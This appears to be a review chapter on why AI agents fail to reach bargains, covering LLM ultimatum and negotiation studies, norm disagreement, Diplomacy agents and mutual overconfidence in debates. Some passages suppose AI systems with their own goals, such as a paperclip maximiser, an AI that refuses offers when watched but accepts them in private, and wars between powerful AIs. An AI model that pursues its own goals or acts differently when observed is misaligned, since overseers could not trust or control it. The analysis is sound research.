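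Polachek and colleagues compared what ten models offered when the other player could refuse and when it couldn't. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, generally offered more when the other player could refuse. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more when it couldn't, so the risk of refusal can't explain their generosity.

The extreme modes may also be less common in consumer products. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two Gemini models, and all five offered 30–47% on average. They still gave up 25–63% of the feasible payoff, and they demanded 11–26 percentage points more when they acted for a person.

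### Prompted personalities

If a model's bargaining behaviour comes from a stable disposition, it should stay the same when the model's role changes. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When artificial minds negotiate*, using 17 open models of up to 20 billion parameters. Their prompts described five levels of the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how far someone pursues their own interests at other people's expense. The levels ranged from a person who puts fairness and cooperation first to one who is ruthless and willing to inflict harm.

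Proposers chose between an even split of €40 and keeping €32. Responders always faced the second split and could take €8 or refuse.

At the least selfish level, the models made the fair offer 91% of the time, and at the most selfish level 17%. People whose personalities psychologists had measured made it 90% and 34% of the time at the corresponding levels. Fair offers became less common with selfishness in both groups, but the drop was larger in the models. It was larger still in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which the researchers tested on a smaller scale. Those two models always made the fair offer at the two least selfish levels and never at the other three.

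As responders, the models accepted about 80% of the unfair offers overall, almost the same as people, but selfishness had no consistent effect. Acceptance rose from 69% at the first level of selfishness to 92% at the third, then fell to 75% at the fifth. GPT-5.1 accepted every offer at every level. More selfish people refused far more often than less selfish people. (The paper's introduction describes the opposite result, but its figures show more refusals.)

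The responders' explanations changed even though their choices mostly didn't. Across both roles, the word "fairness" appeared in 89% of explanations at the least selfish level and 9% at the most selfish. This is another reason not to infer a model's motives from what it writes.

Ferraz and colleagues also tried stronger descriptions with five of the models, and acceptance then rose as the descriptions became more selfish. But these descriptions nearly gave away the answer. The most selfish one included the statement that taking €8 was objectively better for the responder than taking nothing.

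A model's offers seem to depend largely on the character it has been given. Whether it accepts an offer depends more on which model it is. The average acceptance rate ranged from 20% for an uncensored version of Llama 2 to 100% for five models. Accepting every time could reflect a stable disposition, or just a comparison between getting €8 and getting nothing.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of a more general mechanism in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers compared the model's internal activity when prompts told it to be generous or selfish in the dictator game. They then added the difference to its activity in other games, without any personality prompt. Shifting the activity in the generous direction raised both the model's ultimatum offers and the minimum it would accept, and shifting it in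 the selfish direction lowered both. Its answers to three unrelated reasoning puzzles hardly changed.

The researchers' findings look more like a concern for equal shares than greater kindness, since a responder that had simply become kinder would accept lower offers. This concern appears to hold across games, but a prompt can strengthen or weaken it, so it is unlikely to be a fixed preference.

### Is refusing a low offer a mistake?

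Refusing €8 to get nothing looks irrational, but only if the responder cares about nothing except its own money. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt for someone who dislikes being behind. If a responder gets x and the proposer gets a larger amount y, the responder's utility is

x − α(y − x),

where α measures how much it dislikes the gap. With α = 0.5, an offer of 20 out of 100 is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, so refusing, which is worth 0, is the better choice. The lowest acceptable offer is 25. This responder isn't making a mistake; its reservation price is just higher than the textbook assumes.

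A responder might also refuse in order to be known as tough. Turning down 20 today costs 20, but if that raises the next offer from 20 to 50, the responder comes out 10 ahead. Or it might refuse without any such purpose, because it is following a rule it picked up from other people's behaviour.

Researchers can test the second explanation by preventing refusals from affecting later offers. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, matched people anonymously over 48 games and told proposers nothing about the results until the end. In some games a refusal left both players with nothing, while in others the proposer still kept their share. Only the responders knew which kind of game they were playing.

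People refused 33.3% of unfair offers when refusing hurt the proposer and 6.5% when it didn't, even though they reported more anger in the second case. Reputation can't explain the refusals, and neither can anger alone. People seem to have wanted either to make the result more equal or to punish the proposer, but the comparison can't show which. Some earlier experiments found similar refusal rates in both kinds of game, so the role of emotion is still in dispute.

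Copying is a more serious possibility for language models, because their training text often describes this game and how people play it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models refuse more unfair offers when researchers steer them towards sadness or disgust, as people do when they feel these emotions. It suggests that the models may have learned this from accounts of the human experiments. Araujo and Uhlig doubt that copying matters much, but they base this on the models' stated reasons.

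Changing the payoffs gives a more direct test. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, offered twelve small open models between 10 and 50 points out of 100, first under the normal rules and then with 40 points for refusing. Under the second rules, a responder that maximises its points should refuse anything below 40, while one that has memorised the human pattern might still accept offers of around a third.

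Only one model, a small reasoning model, set its threshold correctly. Two others moved theirs part of the way, and two moved in the wrong direction. Qwen3-32B had no clear threshold under the normal rules, but under the new ones it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, losing a few points each time it accepted. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised boundary. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove rationality either.

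These were small models, and the successful one was the only reasoning model in the group. The result is weak evidence about frontier systems, but the method would work on them too. Researchers could test for reputation effects just as simply, by telling the model in some games that future partners will learn of its refusals and in others that nobody will.

### An AI that doesn't care about fairness

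Suppose an AI that only wants paperclips gets a final offer of 20 out of 100 units of computing capacity. If it refuses because it copied a human habit, it loses 20 units and gains nothing, so it has reason to drop the habit. If training had also given it a real dislike of unequal shares, fairness would be one of its goals too. Two agents with this dislike could still reach a deal. With α = 0.5, each would accept as little as 25 units, so any split between 25 and 75 would be acceptable to both.

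Refusals that build a reputation are different, because they can benefit even an AI with no interest in fairness. Such an AI might refuse 20 when future partners are watching and accept the same offer in private. Better reasoning wouldn't remove this behaviour as long as it remained useful. Near-equal splits can arise for similar reasons. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes simulated agents that learn to divide fairly, without any human text, when they give enough weight to past experience and future rewards.

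A selfish AI would not always make low offers either. It would have to estimate what the responder will accept, and the textbook assumption that responders accept any positive offer is a bad estimate for many people and some models. A copy of GPT-5 mini would accept the model's average offer of 7.5%, but Mistral, which demands 47% on average, would usually reject it, leaving both with nothing.

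## Agents trained apart with different fairness norms

Two agents can also fail to agree when each asks only for what it considers fair.

Suppose A and B can choose outcome X, which gives A 10 and B 2, or outcome Y, which gives A 6 and B 5. If they don't agree, both get nothing. An agent that maximises the total prefers X, because 12 is more than 11. An agent that protects whoever is worse off prefers Y, because 5 is more than 2. Both norms are reasonable, and both are impartial, since neither would give a different answer if A and B swapped places. Yet if A holds the first norm, B holds the second and neither gives way, they get nothing, even though either outcome would have been better for both.

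Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement in their 2021 paper, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They represent each norm as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome using both parties' payoffs. The problem arises when developers train agents separately on welfare functions that favour different outcomes.

Some conflicts of interest don't cause this problem. In a classic example, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If Bach is worth 3 to the first and 2 to the second, and Stravinsky is worth the reverse, they can toss a coin. Each then gets 2.5 on average, and every impartial norm recommends this. But if Bach is worth 4 to the first and 1 to the second, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, the norms recommend different choices. Maximising the total value favours Bach,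 and protecting the worse-off person favours Stravinsky. Nash's product, which multiplies the two people's average values, favours the coin toss. The toss scores 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either concert.

### Meeting a partner from another training run

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games. Two have only one obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if neither defects. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 by taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. They therefore do best together if each collects only coins of its own colour.

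The other two games, a repeated version of the unequal concert game and a new version of the Coin Game, leave room for disagreement. The new Coin Game has two kinds of coin. The players can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a disagreement coin. The total payoff is highest if the players always go for cooperation coins, but a norm against inequality lets the player who gains less take a disagreement coin from time to time.

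The experiments used two learning algorithms. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) adjusts an agent's parameters, taking into account how the change will affect what its opponent learns next. It has no explicit fairness norm. The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains one strategy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to minimise the opponent's reward. The agent follows the first strategy until it detects a defection, then punishes the opponent with the second. Some of these agents maximised the players' total reward, and others maximised that total minus a penalty for inequality.

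Each agent then played with its training partner and with partners from separate training runs, some with the same norm and some with a different one. A score of 0 meant cooperation had failed completely, and a score of 1 meant the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the norms, so the scoring favored neither norm.

In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the other two games, scores fell slightly when the partners had the same norm and steeply when they had different ones. In the concert game, LOLA agents learned to choose Bach in some runs and Stravinsky in others, although nobody had given them conflicting norms. They then failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, even though nothing had looked wrong in training.

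Some of the other results depend on how the researchers selected and labelled their agents. They discarded tit-for-tat agents that were supposed to maximise the total but had learned the more equal outcome. In the new Coin Game, most LOLA agents favoured equality, so they labelled those with slightly less equal outcomes as maximising the total. Mixing these two groups caused little extra failure.

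Tit-for-tat agents failed for different reasons in the two games. In the concert game, they could not react to a different norm, so they kept choosing different concerts. In the Coin Game, they sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for a defection and punished it.

### Agents that can switch norms

To fix this, Stastny and colleagues built norm-adaptive agents, which can follow any norm on a list. Each agent starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following another norm on the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only if no norm on the list explains what the partner did.

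In the table of average scores for the new Coin Game, the rows give one player's norms and the columns give the other's.

| | Total only | Equality only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst score, 0.12, rises to 0.69 if the player with the equality norm becomes flexible and to 0.91 if the other player does. So one flexible agent can be enough, as long as its list of norms includes the one its partner insists on.

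Agents with the same two norms score 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swap norms, probably because one player gains less than the other from cooperation coins. If the player who gains less has the equality norm, it takes extra coins, and its partner, which cares only about the total, punishes it. If the player who gains more has the equality norm, it would let its partner take extra coins, but the partner doesn't try to. Different norms may therefore do the most harm when each favours the agent that holds it.

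These agents had advantages that real ones might lack. The researchers wrote the list of norms and the rule for switching, and the tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards. Without that knowledge, they would find it much harder to tell a partner with a different norm from one that was just grabbing more.

Flexibility also makes an agent exploitable, because a partner that accepts only its favourite norm will always get it. Insisting can therefore be a rational gamble, as with the locked-in demands of 59. If two flexible agents would toss a coin between X and Y in the opening example, A does better by insisting on X when it thinks there is less than a 25% chance that B will insist on Y. B's threshold for insisting on Y is 43%, because giving in to a stubborn A would earn it only 2.

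Stastny and colleagues argue that some loss is unavoidable if both agents refuse to be exploitable. In the example, A can't get more than 6 by holding out for X against a partner committed to Y. If it could, A would have a reason to break an agreement on Y, so Y would not be stable. By the same reasoning, B can't get more than 2. So even if the agents can communicate, they can get at most 6 and 2, a total of 8 instead of the 11 or 12 available. They may do much worse if each treats the other's norm as a defection and punishes it forever.

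### Conventions in Diplomacy

Researchers saw a related problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players need temporary allies to make progress, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves. For example, one player can support another's attack, but only if their orders match exactly.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. It beat top human players in a two-player version. In the full seven-player game, equally good players would average 14.3% each. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA also did not learn a universal way to play. When the researchers trained a second DORA from a different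 random starting point, each scored only 3–8% among six copies of the other.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept the self-play but penalised moves that people would be unlikely to make. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, one version of Diplodocus ranked first, though the margins of error were large, and DORA ranked 32nd.

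Diplomacy is only indirect evidence about bargaining. Its conventions mostly concern how to work together rather than what is fair, and the scores always add up to the same total, so one player's loss is a gain for the others. But DORA's results show that agents can be very good at a game and still cooperate badly with players who learned it separately. Language models might be less prone to this because they all learn from human writing, which could give them shared conventions.

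### Twenty-five language models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and simple programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, all frontier models, played only the programmed strategies.

The models were fairly similar in some respects. They made matching choices in 62–85% of rounds in coordination games, and their competitiveness scores ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. They also reasoned to a broadly similar depth about what other players would do. These results did not differ systematically between developers.

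Cooperation varied far more between models. Across ten games, including several forms of the prisoner's dilemma, the average rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated about 70% of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% for version 2.0 to 57% for version 3. Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation does. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 54%, so the developer alone doesn't reliably predict how often a particular model cooperates.

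Another problem with comparing cheap and frontier models is that they faced different opponents. When Affonso measured how models responded to the previous round, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated 72% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 50%. Both models cooperated much more after their opponent did, so the difference in opponents probably explains some of the 32-point gap between them.

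Agents can do badly by failing to cooperate even when they don't disagree about fairness. GPT-5 Nano almost always defects, and many other models respond by defecting too. When both players defect in the standard prisoner's dilemma, each gets 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A different fairness norm wouldn't fix this bargaining failure, because the players need trust or some way to hold each other to an agreement.

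The negotiation games are more relevant to whether the models could agree on a division. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, and the more cooperative models didn't demand less. In one of these games, two players simultaneously demand shares of 100, and each gets what it demanded if the total is 100 or less. Otherwise both get nothing. Judging by the averages, most pairs would reach a deal, though two players that each demanded 32 would leave 36 unclaimed.

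Averages can hide failures, though. A model that demanded 40 half the time and 60 the other half would average 50, but two such models would fail to agree in a quarter of games, when both demanded 60. The game also has an obvious fair answer, 50 each, so it can't show what the models would do if maximizing the total and maximizing the worse-off player's share required different outcomes. Affonso's results therefore neither show that different cooperation rates lead to failed agreements nor rule out conflicts over fairness.

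Some models might struggle to recover from such a conflict. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84% of the time after its opponent cooperated, but only 0.3% of the time after a defection. If it treated a different fairness norm as a defection, as the tit-for-tat agents did in the Coin Game, it might never cooperate again.

The last of ten rounds gives some evidence about why models cooperate, because the opponent can no longer punish a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. Affonso suggests that the Claude model values cooperation for its own sake while the Gemini model uses it to build a reputation. But the Claude model may not have worked out that defecting was now safe.

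### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can be exploited if it always yields, and may get nothing if it never does. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a rule between these extremes in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under his rule, an agent accepts a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also ends up with less than it would have got from a deal the agent considers fair.

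The article *ultimatum game* describes how Yudkowsky would apply this to a single offer. Suppose a responder thinks $5 out of $10 is fair, but the proposer wants to keep $6. If the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, which is no more than it would get from offering an even split. In general, if the proposer wants to keep k dollars, with k > 5, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/k.

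| Proposer wants to keep | Highest acceptance probability | Responder's average at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

This is gentler than refusing every unfair offer. Under that stricter rule, two agents who thought the fair share was $5.00 and $4.99 could both end up with nothing because of a one-cent disagreement. *Probabilistic Negotiation* adds that a low offer may be an honest mistake, so there is no need to wipe out all that the proposer hoped to gain.

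Human responders reject low offers so often that each dollar taken off an offer costs the proposer about 80 cents on average. Such harsh punishment can make sense if some responders are softer than others. Suppose most responders accept $3 out of $10 with 70% probability, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but some accept with 90% probability, which gives $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, offering $3 earns the proposer more than offering $5. A responder that can't prove it isn't soft may therefore need to refuse low offers more often.

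Yudkowsky's rule deters low offers only if the proposer can predict that the responder will follow it. For example, the responder might have a reputation to protect, or the proposer might be able to read the responder's code. Once a $4 offer has arrived, refusing it costs the responder $4, but Yudkowsky argues that rational agents who can predict each other would consider how their answers affect the offers they get. Nobody has formally derived the rule from a general theory of rational choice, and the rule doesn't explain why $5 is the fair amount.

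Like refusals that build a reputation, this rule could benefit even an AI that doesn't care about fairness.

The rule has a real cost when both sides are sincere. Suppose A believes it deserves a share a of the surplus and B believes it deserves b, where a and b add up to more than 1. If A asks for a, B will accept with a probability just below (1 − b)/a, so the deal fails with a probability just above

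(a + b − 1)/a.

If A thinks it deserves 60% and B thinks it deserves 50%, about 17% of deals fail. If each thinks it deserves 60%, a third fail, and if each thinks it deserves 80%, three quarters fail.

The rule also gives an honest agent with an unusual norm hardly any incentive to change, although an agent gains nothing by lying about what it considers fair. In the first of these cases, A gets just under half the surplus on average by asking for 60%, and exactly half by offering an even split. But B's average falls from 50% to about 33% when A asks for 60%.

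Yudkowsky deliberately accepted some waste. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also leave agents with no incentive to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky aimed to give up as little efficiency as possible. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised the idea to games with more players, giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

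In the opening example, B thinks A should get 6. If A proposes X, which would give A 10, B accepts with probability just below 60%. On average, A then gets just under 6 and B gets just under 1.2. Both do better than if they had refused to compromise at all, but both would have done better still by choosing Y.

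## Debating models that both expect to win

Two agents can agree on what is fair and still fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a fight. Suppose A and B both accept Nash's rule for dividing the resource worth 100, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then calculates that the rule gives it 70.

### How much optimism a deal can absorb

Set the stake to 1. A expects to win with probability p_A and to lose c_A by fighting, so A won't accept a share smaller than p_A − c_A. In the same way, B won't accept less than p_B − c_B. The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so a peaceful split that satisfies both sides exists only if

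(p_A − c_A) + (p_B − c_B) ≤ 1.

This is the same as

p_A + p_B − 1 ≤ c_A + c_B.

A deal is possible if the two sides' combined cost of fighting, as a share of the stake, is at least the amount by which their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100%. Accurate estimates add up to 100%, so any cost of fighting leaves room for a deal. If each side puts its chance of winning at 75%, the estimates add up to 150%, and the combined cost must be at least half the stake for any split to satisfy both.

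In the example of the resource worth 100, the combined costs are 20. With 75% estimates, A and B would each demand at least 65, so they would fight. With 60% estimates, they could still make a deal, but both would accept only an even split. Mild optimism therefore doesn't cause a fight by itself, but it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, so other obstacles, such as private information, can more easily prevent one.

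One overconfident side is enough to prevent a deal. If B correctly puts its chance of winning at 50% and A puts its own at 90%, B will concede at most 60 and A wants at least 80.

### Sixty debates

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) looked for this pattern in language models. They used debates because only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances should add up to 100%. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, argued for or against policy proposals in three rounds. After each round, both debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

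The researchers ran 60 debates between different models. They also had models debate identical copies of themselves, and in one version told each copy that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. The last column below uses the condition derived above to give the combined costs, as a share of the stake, that would make a deal possible if the average closing ratings were beliefs about a fight.

| Opponent | Average opening confidence | Average closing confidence | Debates where both claimed at least 75% | Costs needed for a deal |
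|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | 72.9% | 83% | 61.7% | 66% |
| Identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35% | 50% |
| Identical copy, told 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% | 14% |

The rise in confidence during the debates is harder to justify than the high starting point. Before a debate, a model might not know how good its opponent is. By the end, both sides have seen the same speeches, and whatever raises one side's chance of winning should lower the other's. Average confidence should therefore have moved towards 50%, but it rose. Even the copies that started at 50% became more confident, though not enough to prevent a deal in the example where fighting costs 20% of the stake.

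The 50% benchmark isn't right for every debater. The side opposing the proposal won about 70% of the time, so a model on that side could reasonably have rated its chances at 70%. But its opponent's rating should then have been 30%, so this advantage can't explain why the two ratings added up to more than 100%.

People are overconfident about debates too. Prasad and Nguyen put human debaters' confidence of winning at about 65%, close to the models' confidence at the start of a debate against a copy of themselves. The models' confidence rose less when a prompt made them consider how they might lose.

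### Newer models

Most of these models were fairly weak by 2026 standards, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the debates with newer ones, so it is unknown whether the effect has shrunk. The closest recent evidence comes from models predicting their own success at programming, which doesn't involve an opponent.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code and another estimated whether it worked. After seeing the finished attempts, the GPT model predicted success 73% of the time on average, but only 35% of the attempts succeeded.

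*MarketBench* (2026) found a more mixed pattern on 93 easier tasks. Six models solved between 75% and 81% of them, but the success rates they predicted for themselves averaged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro was sharply overconfident, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini were underconfident.

So newer models can still misjudge themselves badly, though not always in the same direction. This may be because their confidence doesn't change enough with a task's difficulty, which would make them look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Two underconfident rivals would have more room for a deal. But a model that underestimates its programming ability could still overestimate its chances against an opponent, so these results can't replace new debates.

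### People in settlement talks

*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites several studies finding that human litigants often fail to settle when both are optimistic about winning in court. These findings alone don't show that optimism causes the failures, but Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments showing that it does. They trace the optimism to a self-serving bias, a tendency to evaluate information selectively in one's own favour.

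In these experiments, one person played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a real judge had awarded. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they didn't settle, the driver paid the judge's award of $30,560. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as the defendants', although both sides had an incentive to guess accurately.

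To test whether the bias caused the failures, the researchers varied when people learned which side they were on (described in Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Some people knew their role before they read the evidence. Others learned it only after they had read the evidence and made their guesses, so they had no side to favour while reading. The timing affected how often pairs settled, but it no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for how far apart the two people's perceptions were.

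*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) then tested a way to remove the bias. Forty-nine pairs of business students negotiated the same case, and in about half the pairs, both people first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 in those pairs and $21,783 in the others, and 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The instructions may also have hinted at what the researchers wanted, but the effect is large.

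We can use the legal fees to compare these results with the mutual optimism condition. Each side in a pair that never settled paid $25,000, so agreeing at the first exchange of bids would have saved the pair $50,000, enough to cover a gap of up to that amount between their guesses. The average gap among pairs that failed to settle was $41,800, so a typical one could have settled at first. After one failed exchange, however, only $40,000 in fees could still be saved, which was too little to cover that gap.

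Warning people about the bias didn't help. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Making people list their own weaknesses is similar to prompting models to consider how they might lose, and both worked better than one might expect from such small changes.

Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study in which researchers asked Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards which other districts they considered comparable to their own. The study found that their judgments of fairness were self-serving and that this affected strikes. Both sides may have answered strategically, but the laboratory experiments make bias a plausible explanation.

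### Knowing a rival and using the knowledge

More accurate information about the other side should reduce mutual optimism, but only if the agents use it. Two studies from 2026 test whether language models use what they know about an opponent. Both studies are about hidden prices and preferences, not the odds of winning a fight.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called TERMS-Bench. A model plays a buyer or seller and haggles over one price with a simulated opponent. The model can't see the opponent's reservation price, urgency or stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A program makes all the opponent's decisions, and a language model only puts them into words. The researchers therefore know how the opponent will behave and can calculate a reference strategy that is close to the best possible.

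Each of 13 models played 1,800 games. To find out why they fell short of the reference strategy, the researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the model had to work out the opponent's type from its prices and messages. In the second, it also received, every round, the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to each type. In the third, it was told the opponent's type. The table gives the share of each model's shortfall that the extra information removed.

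| Model | Removed by exact probabilities | Further removed by the truth | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, did slightly worse when given the exact probabilities and gained little even from being told the opponent's actual type, because it couldn't make good use of the information. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the probabilities but a great deal from being told the type. It then did better than the reference strategy, which has to infer the type.

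The stronger models thus seem able to act on a known fact but struggle to act on probabilities. That would be a serious weakness in a real conflict, where both sides usually have only probabilities. But Zhang and colleagues also report a more extreme test, in which frontier models closed only a limited part of the gap even when hidden information was exposed. It isn't clear how well the result for Claude Opus 4.7 would hold for other strong models.

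Other results also show that models can know more about an opponent without bargaining better. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its opponents but ranked only ninth in the share of the surplus it obtained. None of the frontier models' beliefs became more accurate over ten rounds of haggling. Every model did worse when the opponent's messages revealed its stance than when they were neutral, because friendly messages led models to concede too much and pressure made them behave erratically.

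These mistakes rarely prevented a deal. Every model reached more than 93% of the possible deals except GPT-4o mini, which reached only 52%. So most of what the models lost went to their opponents, which isn't a bargaining failure. The simulated opponent also made concessions over time, so the test can't show what happens when neither side concedes.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The copies had to settle ten terms, such as price, colour, warranty and delivery date. The two sides had different priorities, which left room for trades that helped both, like the exchange of toys in Nash's example. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each side's result was scored from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for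 the best possible deal for that side.

| Who was informed | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is large compared with the margin of error, but the seller's loss of 0.044 could be chance. The rise in failed negotiations from 13% to 22% could also be chance, since each condition had only 100 trials and a second run of the uninformed condition produced 5% failures. There is no sign that the information helped the seller.

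The models' written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, but sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options for features such as the interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

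Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents write down what they would give up and what they wanted in return before each offer. This produced sensible individual offers, but the agents didn't build on each other's proposals. When both sides were informed, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, which could again be due to chance, and completed deals were no closer to efficient. The ranked lists had helped more, bringing completed deals closer to the best available trades, although the informed side wasn't the one that benefited.

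DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results, but both models date from 2025. They may accommodate the other side because they were trained as assistants, and an AI with its own goals would have reason not to. For now, this habit makes deals easier to reach, whereas mutual optimism makes them harder.

### Would experience correct the mistake?

Confidence in winning a debate is different from a belief about relative power. The models had to argue for an assigned side, so a high rating may have been part of playing a confident debater, and they had no stake in being accurate. Prasad and Nguyen also found that models' private reasoning sometimes didn't match the confidence they stated publicly, so a rating may not reveal what a model would act on. Debates also depend on a judge's opinion, while rivals can count at least some of each other's computers or weapons. The 61.7% figure therefore doesn't estimate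 how often two AIs would misjudge a war. Simulated crises are a closer test, because models in them have to judge a rival's strength and intentions.

A capable agent would also have reason to correct its overconfidence, and feedback can help. In *MarketBench*, models made more useful predictions after seeing a short record of their own past results. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, one researcher suggests that a chatbot might judge itself more accurately after thousands or millions of trials. Another notes that models often fail to learn from their own behaviour.

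How well a model learns to predict its opponent depends heavily on what the feedback rewards. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained models to play well against an opponent and then tested how accurately they could predict its next move. Their play improved and their average squared error fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but this was still much worse than the 0.052 they would have scored by always giving the same probability. Training another model directly on the probabilities worked much better. When it also received a description of the opponent, its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the 0.059 for a fixed guess.

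So developers who know the right answers can train models to make accurate estimates, but training an agent to win may not make its estimates accurate. Even accurate estimates may not be enough. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which concerns models that debate to find a correct answer together, points out that agents may ignore well-calibrated confidence scores or respond to them badly. Its method therefore trains models both to state their own confidence accurately and to use other agents' confidence.

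Real conflicts between powerful AIs would provide little feedback. Suppose an agent thinks it wins 75% of its fights, but the true figure is 50%. Each loss favors the true figure by only 2 to 1, and each win favors the false one by 1.5 to 1. On average, the agent would need about 21 fights to get evidence favoring the true figure by 20 to 1. If the first fight is decisive, the loser may not survive to learn from it, and the winner will have more reason to trust its estimate.

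For similar reasons, experience often fails to correct people. Babcock and colleagues argue that litigants would have to go to trial many times, and lose more than they expected, before they blamed their own judgment instead of unfair judges. Experienced trial lawyers seem to have the same bias.

An AI might instead practise on thousands of simulated conflicts. This could correct a general tendency to expect victory, but the AI's estimates for a particular war would still depend on how well the simulation represented the rival, including any strengths the rival had hidden.

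## Negotiators trained to hold out or to close the deal

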